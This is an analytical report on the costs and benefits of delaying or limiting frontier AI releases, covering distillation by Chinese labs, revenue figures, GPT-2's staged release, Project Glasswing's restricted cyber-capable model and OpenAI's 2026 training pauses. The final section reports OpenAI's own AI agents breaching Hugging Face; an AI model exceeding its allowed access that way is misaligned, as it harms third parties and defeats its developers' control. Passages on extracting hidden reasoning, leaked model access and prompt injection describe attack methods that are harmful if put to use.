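Estimates of the lead depend about as much on the choice of test as on the date. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese developers may be training their models to do well on the published tests, possibly without meaning to.

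All these figures compare released models. In a December 2026 analysis, the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that release dates understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. It adds two months, the author's personal estimate, to Epoch's seven, for a total of about nine.

The figures also measure the time since American models were as good as today's Chinese ones. China may need more or less time than that to reach today's American level, depending partly on how much help Chinese developers continue to get from American models.

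### What Chinese developers gain from American models

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated how much distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps Chinese developers. As ChinaTalk describes the estimate, the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

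80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, says the same gain is equivalent to having four times as many chips. The two descriptions agree if every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings and is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

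Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had found DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In a later report, Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

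It is less clear how much they learned from these messages. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The Institute for Progress calibrated its estimate partly on DeepSeek experiments like this one. But a small model can gain a lot from a much larger one, and the same method may improve a model less if it is already close to the frontier.

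Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which is similar to the institute's result. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical, describing the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed as very mixed and pointing out that nobody outside the companies knows how much other use went untracked. Just Security, a journal on national security law, also considers the gain from any one campaign hard to measure from outside. The 6.5 months is therefore a plausible central estimate, but the true figure could be much lower or higher.

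ChinaTalk suspects the total help is somewhat larger, because distillation is only one part of drafting, its term for all the ways a follower gains from a leader's earlier work. Frontier developers pay high prices for new datasets and for training environments, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. Sellers often offer the same material to more buyers at far lower prices a few months later. A follower can also hire the leader's staff, pick up its research ideas or steal its models.

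Just knowing that something is possible sometimes helps others reproduce it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although its developer had published little about how it worked. Similarly, several laboratories released reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one, o1.

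### A six-month delay in release

Suppose American developers hold every finished model for six months longer before release, while they go on training and using their models as before. Without the delay, on ChinaTalk's figures, a developer finishes a model in month 0 and releases it in month 2, and a Chinese rival matches it in month 9. The effect of the delay depends on how much the rival needs the American release:

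| Case | Release | Rival matches the model | Gap between public models | Gap between the American internal model and the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra delay | Month 2 | Month 9 | 7 months | 9 months |
| Delay, and the rival does not slow | Month 8 | Month 9 | 1 month | 9 months |
| Delay, and the rival slows by half as much | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months | 12 months |
| Delay, and the rival depends wholly on releases | Month 8 | Month 15 | 7 months | 15 months |

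If the rival does not slow down during a six-month release delay, American companies lose nearly all of their market advantage but none of their lead in unreleased models. If the rival can only copy models it can use, it receives everything six months later, so the gap in public models stays the same and the gap in unreleased models grows. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the gap in unreleased models and might widen it.

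This protection is limited to the time a rival gains from distillation. If distillation saves a rival 6.5 months, the rival would match the model without it in month 15.5. Delaying release by a year would therefore set the rival back by only 6.5 months. The American model would come out in month 14, and the public gap would shrink to a month and a half.

The table also describes the pattern once every model is arriving six months late, but the first delay can look worse. Suppose American developers normally release a model every four months and a wholly dependent rival matches each one seven months after its release. If the next model is six months late, it arrives ten months after the last one, and by then the rival's equivalent of that last model has been on the market for three months. Commentators would probably say that China had caught up, even though its progress depended entirely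 on American releases.

There are several reasons to doubt that rivals depend so heavily on releases. The first is that much of what rivals learn from a leading developer doesn't require a release. Staff change jobs, ideas spread and spies steal secrets while a model is unreleased. A developer that announces impressive results without selling the model also shows its rivals what is possible.

American developers have also begun to block distillation by other means. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning their models produce before answering, and check for attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests this cuts the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these defences last, rivals will gain less from each release and so lose less when one is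 delayed, but the American lead should also be larger before any delay. If the defences removed the whole 6.5 months, Chinese models would trail public American ones by about 13.5 months, and a six-month delay would leave a public gap of 7.5 months, slightly more than Epoch's average.

Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to its Claude models through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and the answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Programming is particularly hard to protect because many of a model's actions, such as editing files and running tests, happen on the customer's computer. A rival can copy those actions and use tests to check which code works. MiniMax, which concentrated on this kind of programming,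 accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns that Toner described.

The remaining objection is that China innovates too. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on making models more efficient. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying could narrow the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake them. Developers that don't distill will not slow down much when an American release is late. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both doubt that companies with few chips discover better methods faster than companies with many, because having more chips lets a company run more experiments. It seems reasonable to expect most Chinese developers to slow somewhat and some hardly at all, so the likely result is somewhere in the middle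 of the table.

### Limits on development

Unlike a release delay, a limit on computing power slows the leader's own research. The effect can be roughly estimated from the Institute for Progress's figures. If American developers gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold. That is a loss of one doubling out of four, so the lead that computing power supports would shrink by a quarter, from 13 months to 9.75. If distillation still recovered half of the lead, the remaining gap would be 4.9 months instead of 6.5. If it still recovered the full 6.5 months, the gap would be 3.25.

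A 50% cut in computing power would shrink American developers' public lead by between a quarter and half. This estimate depends on the past relationship between computing power and capability continuing, and on the cut lasting long enough to have its full effect. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that such limits would eliminate a sizable part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

China's supply of chips can also change. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours, and the largest channel is renting them in foreign data centres. If tighter rules halved China's computing power at the same time, the ratio would return to 16 to 1 and the American lead would recover. Supply may already be tightening. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced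 chips.

The loss from limiting AI-run research, in which AI models do much of the work of improving their successors, is harder to estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such research doubles a developer's speed and that the leader starts seven months ahead, measured in months of ordinary progress. After six months at double speed, its lead over an unassisted rival would be 13 months. If a regulator banned AI-run research for those six months, the lead would stay at seven months, so the leader would miss a six-month gain rather than lose any of its existing lead.

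The result is much worse if only the rival has AI-run research, because the lead then falls from seven months to one. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, warns that Chinese developers get closer to this kind of research with each generation of American models they distil. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

Delaying a release takes little away from the lead because the company can keep using its strongest models internally, but for the same reason it does little to slow the growth of capabilities. Limiting development does slow that growth, but it uses up some of the lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, but Qian found no agreement on how large a lead would be enough.

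### Revenue at stake

Anthropic's prospectus for its first public sale of shares, filed on 26 October 2026, reported revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Most of this comes from customers who pay by usage. Second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), or about $0.9 billion a week.

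Six weeks of revenue at that rate is $5.3 billion. A six-week delay would cost the developer far less, only the sales the new model would have added, because customers can keep paying for the existing models. If the new model would have raised sales by 20%, for instance, the loss would be about $1.1 billion.

That calculation leaves out growth. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about 2.4 times that of the first. If new models had caused all of this growth, and a six-week delay pushed all later growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 34% lower at every later date for as long as the company kept growing at that rate. This is an extreme case, because growth slowed in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) and some of the earlier growth must have come from customers finding more uses for models they already had.

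The prospectus figures do not show how much of the growth depended on new models. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. They probably spent more both because the models improved and because more of their employees started using them. To separate these effects, an analyst would need to compare changes in spending among similar customers who did and did not get a new model.

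Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warned that large customers could reduce or stop their spending. Many of them have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. If Anthropic delayed a model, it could therefore lose a large customer within weeks, though the customer could also return quickly once the model came out.

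For a company about to sell shares, investors' reactions may matter more than lost sales. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. If news of a delay cut the $1.5 trillion valuation by 1%, the owners would lose $15 billion on paper, almost three times the company's revenue for six weeks. A fall in the share price doesn't by itself make the public poorer by that amount, but it gives executives a strong reason to keep to schedule.

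Anthropic could afford the direct loss of sales from a single short delay. Mowshowitz estimates that it has $131 billion on hand, about 25 times its revenue over six weeks. He also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, which the company can meet only if its revenue keeps growing for years or investors supply more money. It therefore might not be able to afford a policy of delaying every model.

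Anthropic has already accepted a cost of this sort. Its new measures against distillation might reduce its revenue by 5–7%, according to Hindustan Times, or about $0.6–0.8 billion a quarter at the second-quarter rate. The company says it took these measures partly for national security, but they also protect its lead, so the estimate reflects how much revenue Anthropic is willing to give up for both.

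A developer that delays releasing a finished model can preserve another part of its value by using it internally. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If so, a developer that delays a release this way gives up some current sales but keeps what it considers most important for future ones. Nobody seems to have estimated the dollar value of this internal use. Anthropic also lists it as a danger, warning investors that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety work.

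### Where the lost sales go

A developer that delays a model does best if customers keep using its older models until the new one arrives. Businesses that have built a model into their daily work are the most likely to do so. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as so embedded in customers' software and compliance systems that a rival can't easily displace it. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, whereas switching costs last. If that is right, a delay of a few weeks would not drive many of these customers away.

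A shortage of chips also limits the revenue lost to a delay. According to 80,000 Hours, Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet its cloud customers' demand this year or next. A developer in the same position can sell all its capacity with or without a new model, so by delaying, it loses only the higher price that customers would have paid for better answers.

Customers who leave because of a delay may well go to another American company. ChinaTalk expects delays to reduce American laboratories' revenue but does not assume that Chinese laboratories would gain it. If OpenAI delays a model and Anthropic does not, Anthropic gains many of the sales OpenAI loses, so the United States as a whole loses much less than OpenAI does.

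Chinese models are a stronger alternative for people who care about price. On one programming benchmark, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored about four points below Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at less than a fifth of the cost per test, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). These figures come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models. Mozilla also found that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were Chinese open-weight models in August 2026.

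Chinese models earn little revenue for how heavily they are used. From May to September 2025, closed models received 96% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on models, according to the Linux Foundation. That share predates the 2026 usage figures by about a year and may have fallen since, but it still suggests that a delay could send a lot of work to Chinese models without bringing them much revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours.

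A delay would prevent some spending. A company may wait to automate a task until a model can do it reliably, and both the customer and the developer lose when the task goes undone. That is a social loss, whereas a sale that moves from one developer to another is mostly a private one.

### What users lose

Revenue is a starting point for estimating users' gains. Customers who spent $16.29 billion on Anthropic's models in six months presumably expected to gain at least that much. They may have gained more, because many would have paid a higher price, or less, because some were experimenting. By June 2026, American companies were struggling with AI bills of up to thousands of dollars per employee, and some had begun to set budgets, Hindustan Times reports. The $16.29 billion covers every model that Anthropic sells, but a delay removes only the extra value of one new model.

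If AI raised consumption by 10% a year, as Charles Jones assumes in his model of AI and extinction risk, a six-week delay would reduce consumption by at most about 1.2%, or $460 a year for a person who consumes $40,000. The loss would be that large only if the whole economy got all of its AI progress six weeks later. A delay by one company would have a much smaller effect because people would keep adopting existing models and other companies would keep releasing new ones.

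It may seem obvious that a model delayed by six weeks out of a useful life of a year costs society about 11.5% of the model's benefits. This would be right if everybody used the model fully from the first day to the last. In practice, use builds up. Suppose it rises steadily from nothing to full adoption over a year, and then a successor replaces the model on a fixed date. The loss depends on what users do during the delay:

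| What happens | Share of the year's benefits lost | Share lost if an existing model gives 80% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Users prepare during the delay and catch up at once | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Everybody uses the model fully from the first day | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Adoption starts from nothing when the model comes out | 21.7% | 4.3% |

Slow adoption therefore reduces the loss only if adoption continues during the delay. A company that is training its staff and reorganizing its work around an older model can switch to the new one as soon as it arrives, so it loses only the first weeks, when few people would have used the new model anyway. But if the company can't begin preparing until it has the new model, the delay removes six weeks from the end of the model's life, when use would have been highest. The first case probably fits most improvements to existing assistants, while the second fits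 a model that can do something none of its predecessors could.

A near-equivalent model reduces the loss in every row. The 80% figure is invented, and a benchmark score can't replace it, because a model that scores a few points lower may be just as good for routine letters but useless for a difficult proof. Access to substitutes also varies. Mozilla's comparison uses models that companies host online, but an organization that can't send its data to an outside company has a weaker alternative, because the open models that fit on a single server score ten points below the best.

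If Chinese developers depend on American releases, delaying an American model also delays the cheap substitutes that people elsewhere would have used, including many who would never have paid for the original. The public then loses more than the developer's own customers do. But Anthropic argues that Chinese companies release near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse, so delaying those models would also leave more time to prepare for them.

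The loss from a delay could be greater if it holds back medicine or science. If a new model would lead to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, and the delay postponed the treatment by six weeks, about 115 more people would die. This loss can't be made up later, unlike time lost on a software project. But the calculation applies only if the treatment depends on when the model is released. If the next stage is a clinical trial that can't start before the spring, a six-week delay in the autumn may make no difference.

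Substitutes are often scarcer in research than in office work. Academics took about seven months to get close to AlphaFold 2, and a biologist who needed its predictions during that time could not have used a cheaper chatbot instead. A developer can avoid part of this loss by doing research with the model in-house or by giving selected scientists access. In-house research covers only the problems that the developer's staff choose to work on.

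## Limited releases and what they showed

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training. OpenAI then released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

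Between releases, OpenAI and four research partners studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. Kreps and McCain, of Cornell University, showed people the most readable fake news stories from each version. People found stories from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found less difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. Holding back the largest version after August therefore probably prevented little extra deception.

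Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was also harder to detect. OpenAI's simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI then built and published a stronger detector, which reached about 95% accuracy. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing. Its output quickly came to reflect the ideology, and an existing detector missed most of that text.

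OpenAI also watched public forums for misuse. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but no clear case of anyone doing it, and the talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing, and the people on the forums lacked the skill to do much with any version of the model, so the low level of observed misuse is weak evidence that the delay helped. Meanwhile, students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible.

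Withholding the larger versions also hindered outside research. Zellers and colleagues, who had built a similar text generator, found that it could detect the output of such generators 92% of the time, and argued for releasing large models to help defenders. OpenAI's results only partly support them, because its best detector was a different kind of model. Researchers who wanted the withheld versions had to negotiate access with OpenAI, sometimes at length. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that researchers with early access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and proposes a neutral board to choose who gets access. Nobody seems to have measured how much research the nine-month delay prevented.

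OpenAI published each version of GPT-2 as a file that anyone could copy, so it could not take any of them back. A developer keeps more control by running the model on its own servers. Stability AI did this at first with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the model file 12 days later.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners that would use the model to secure their software: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations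 that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Partners agreed to use Mythos for defence and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, an average of about $2 million per organization. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

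In its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), released after 45 days, Anthropic said that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Outsiders can't check the total because most of the details remain secret until users have had time to update, but some partners have given their own figures. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

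Anthropic itself used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Mythos reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 91% were real flaws and 62% were both real and serious.

Repairs have gone much more slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the count for 22 May to other open-source developers, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated it:

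| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but apparently not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The real number of repairs may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* points out that a repair in the original project protects only the users who install it.

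*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gave a less flattering assessment almost five months after the launch. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, but its detailed list showed 202, with another 245 findings withdrawn by Anthropic. Maintainers had repaired 18 flaws before Anthropic told them.

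The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained earlier about having to take Anthropic's word for so much. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos was at least better than Anthropic's previous model, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Epoch AI (2026), which doesn't rely on Anthropic's list, reports that notable organizations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos, and about 2,500 in July. These counts include flaws found with other models or without any model. VulnCheck (2026), Garrity's employer, could trace only 126 published flaws to Glasswing by the middle of the year.

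These counts don't measure how many attacks the project prevented. Attackers had used one of the 126 flaws, but they might never have discovered the others. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that attackers used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help in the first half of 2026, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. Publishing a flaw also tells attackers where to look. Among the flaws they exploit, the median time from publication to first attack has fallen from 120 days to 80 in a year.

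### Who was left out, and who got in anyway

The first partners were mostly American. On 28 April, the European Commission confirmed that it had no access to Mythos, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026), although Anthropic had briefed the Bank of England. The Next Web reports that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, argued that commercial banks couldn't realistically test their systems against an attacker with Mythos unless they had it too. Its chief banking supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged European governments to ask Anthropic or the US government for access, according to the outlet's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*.

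The choice was only partly Anthropic's. The White House had urged the company not to give more organizations access, citing national security, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI saw an opening, and Payment Expert (2026) reports that George Osborne, who leads the company's work with governments, wrote to the European Commission and EU member states to promise support.

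In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group included few organizations from power, water, healthcare and communications. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 organizations on the list by then were at most about 0.1% of that number.

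Some people used Mythos without permission. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had access from the day the model was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information about Anthropic's practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor, to guess where the model was. They reportedly used Mythos regularly, though not for attacks, and still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

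David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, considered a leak inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said China must already have the model, but offered no evidence beyond the Discord case. The access in that case reportedly came through one of Anthropic's vendors, so it could have happened even if Anthropic had kept Mythos for its own staff and contractors.

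### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic expected defenders to have six to 18 months before another company released a model with similar hacking ability. The best test of that estimate is a simulated attack on a corporate network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

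On 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts. Anthropic may have kept a smaller advantage. In the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, a newer version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Ten attempts are too few for a precise ranking, and nobody was defending either simulated network.

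The time defenders had to prepare depends on what attackers could use. The public version of GPT-5.5 had strict guardrails, and OpenAI gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. Anthropic released Fable 5, its model for general use, in June, also with safeguards. A less scrupulous developer could release an equivalent model without them.

| Milestone | Date | Time after the Mythos announcement |
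|---|---|---|
| A rival's model completes the same simulated attack | 30 April 2026 | 23 days |
| Anthropic publishes its safety documentation for Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Many other companies have similar models, possibly without safeguards (Anthropic's forecast) | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months |

Some partners had begun using Mythos several weeks before the announcement, so they had slightly longer than the table shows. For the rest, 23 days was short, because Anthropic estimates that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, and users then have to install the update. Mozilla made its 271 Firefox repairs in that time, announcing them by 21 April. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported.

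If attackers need a model without safeguards, defenders had much more time. The AI Security Institute puts Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones. If that gap also applies to hacking, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos would arrive between August and November 2026. This is a rough guess, because a model's general ability doesn't determine how well it can attack a network.

Soon after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it and to Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart. Anthropic had to switch Fable 5 off worldwide. The government later allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of American organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By September, Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable.

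### From a closed list to general sale

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra much less, even though it classed the model as Critical in cybersecurity. On 3 September 2026, it began releasing the model to business customers in Daybreak, its vetted-access programme. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, reports that other paying users and developers were to follow within days. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, also describes a release that started with businesses. OpenAI reserved the full hacking functions for a small group of vetted users.

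A few days are enough to find technical faults, but hardly enough for defenders to find and repair flaws, so most of the protection had to come from the safeguards. Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, releasing it first to selected cybersecurity workers on 30 September.

| Model | First outside users | Wider access | What the developer held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organizations | None planned; Fable 5 followed in June | The whole model |
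| GPT-6 Astra, September | Vetted businesses | Paying users, planned within days | Full hacking functions |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Selected cybersecurity workers | Paying customers, after further tests | The whole model at first |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October | All paying subscribers and developers | Immediate | Functions that Astra's safeguards block |

Anthropic also made access easier on 6 October, when it replaced the closed Glasswing list with a programme of three access levels that security professionals can apply for. All three levels include its most capable models, and the original partners moved to the Specialized Access level.

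OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra without a limited first stage, although it had first classed a model as Critical within the previous eight weeks and had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the month before. OpenAI suggested using Terra to read invoices. Help Net Security gives Terra's price as $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a twenty-fifth of Mythos Preview's price.

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's published tests whether Terra's safeguards justify this. The company says that Terra resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of the model. That protects honest users from attackers, but it does not address paying users who want help with an attack. The absence of a known disaster in the first weeks doesn't settle the matter either, because skilled attackers try not to leave evidence of their methods.

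### Limited release compared with delay

Safeguards that block only dangerous functions seem to preserve most of a model's benefits. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on scientific research tasks, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards. The loss is probably much larger for security and biology specialists, whose work the safeguards are most likely to block. Restricting the whole model, as Anthropic did in April, also kept it from programmers and scientists with no interest in hacking. Nobody has measured how much of the model's total benefit remained when only approved users had access.

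The evidence that limited release gave defenders useful time is stronger, but it applies to only part of Anthropic's totals. Anthropic did the open-source scanning itself, so it could have reported those flaws without giving Mythos to any outside company. But it couldn't have searched its partners' private code alone. Without Mythos, those companies would probably have had to wait for a model like GPT-5.5. The Firefox repairs are the best public example of what they would have lost by waiting.

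It is less clear that defenders needed a restricted model. Businesses used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for them. That is over three times as many repairs as Anthropic knew of in open-source projects by November. The flaws may have been easier, and Mythos can find some that Opus can't. But Anthropic attributes much of the speed to businesses fixing their own code. More staff to make repairs may help many defenders more than early access to a better model.

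After seeing maintainers struggle with its reports during the project, Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them. It might have discovered the same problem through its own scanning if it had delayed the release, though the partners' experience made the problem harder to miss. A developer learns little about misuse from a delay or from a release like this one, in which Anthropic chose partners it trusted.

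Limited release also favours the companies on the list. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and customers may prefer a supplier that has already used the strongest model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use Mythos themselves and host it for other participants on their cloud services. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these companies gained business as a result. A complete delay would have denied them this advantage, but it would have left flaws unfixed in software that their competitors use.

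Everyone who updates Firefox benefits from Mozilla's repairs, whether or not they had access to Mythos. A European bank that runs its own decades-old software benefits much less, because nobody outside the bank can find and repair its flaws. The case for widening access is strongest for organizations like this. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind, but for now Anthropic decides who qualifies for access.

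## Delayed models and what the delays cost

Outsiders learn less from a delay than from a limited release because they never receive the model. Most of the evidence about the costs of delay therefore comes from the developers, who have a reason to present each delay as a sacrifice.

### The first Claude and GPT-4

By the summer of 2022, Anthropic, then about 50 people, had finished training the first version of its chatbot Claude. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei decided to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing it. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off a rush of investment in AI. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023.

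In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months. He said Anthropic had been unsure how safe the new technology was and hadn't wanted to start a race. Roughly half of the delay came after ChatGPT's launch had already started the race, so that half could help with safety but not avoid starting a race. Internal testing could reveal only part of what the model could do because, as Amodei also said, you don't truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it.

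TIME estimates that the decision to delay Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei told CFR that it had real commercial consequences. Both claims assume that Claude would have grown as ChatGPT did, and a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve that many users. Anthropic gained some trust, because many people who worked on AI safety took the delay as a sign that the company put safety before money. Amodei told TIME that he suspected the delay was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

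OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but held it back for about seven months, until March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the company spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch. One reason it took this time was what it called acceleration risk, the danger that a launch would make competitors race, lower their safety standards and build powerful systems sooner.

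To study this risk, OpenAI asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how changes to the launch date, the publicity and the way it sold the model would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that another six months of delay would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. The system card gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

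OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra six-month delay. It also cautioned that keeping publicity quiet may not achieve much when anyone can easily try a new capability. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched as a research preview, is the obvious example.

The forecasters considered a benefit of delay that estimates of lost sales leave out. A release shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to spend more, so a developer that waits may slow the whole field as well as itself. Their prediction is hard to check because there is no other GPT-4 launch to compare with, and ChatGPT had already prompted rivals to speed up.

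### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's first pauses of 2026 came after its own AI agents breached Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

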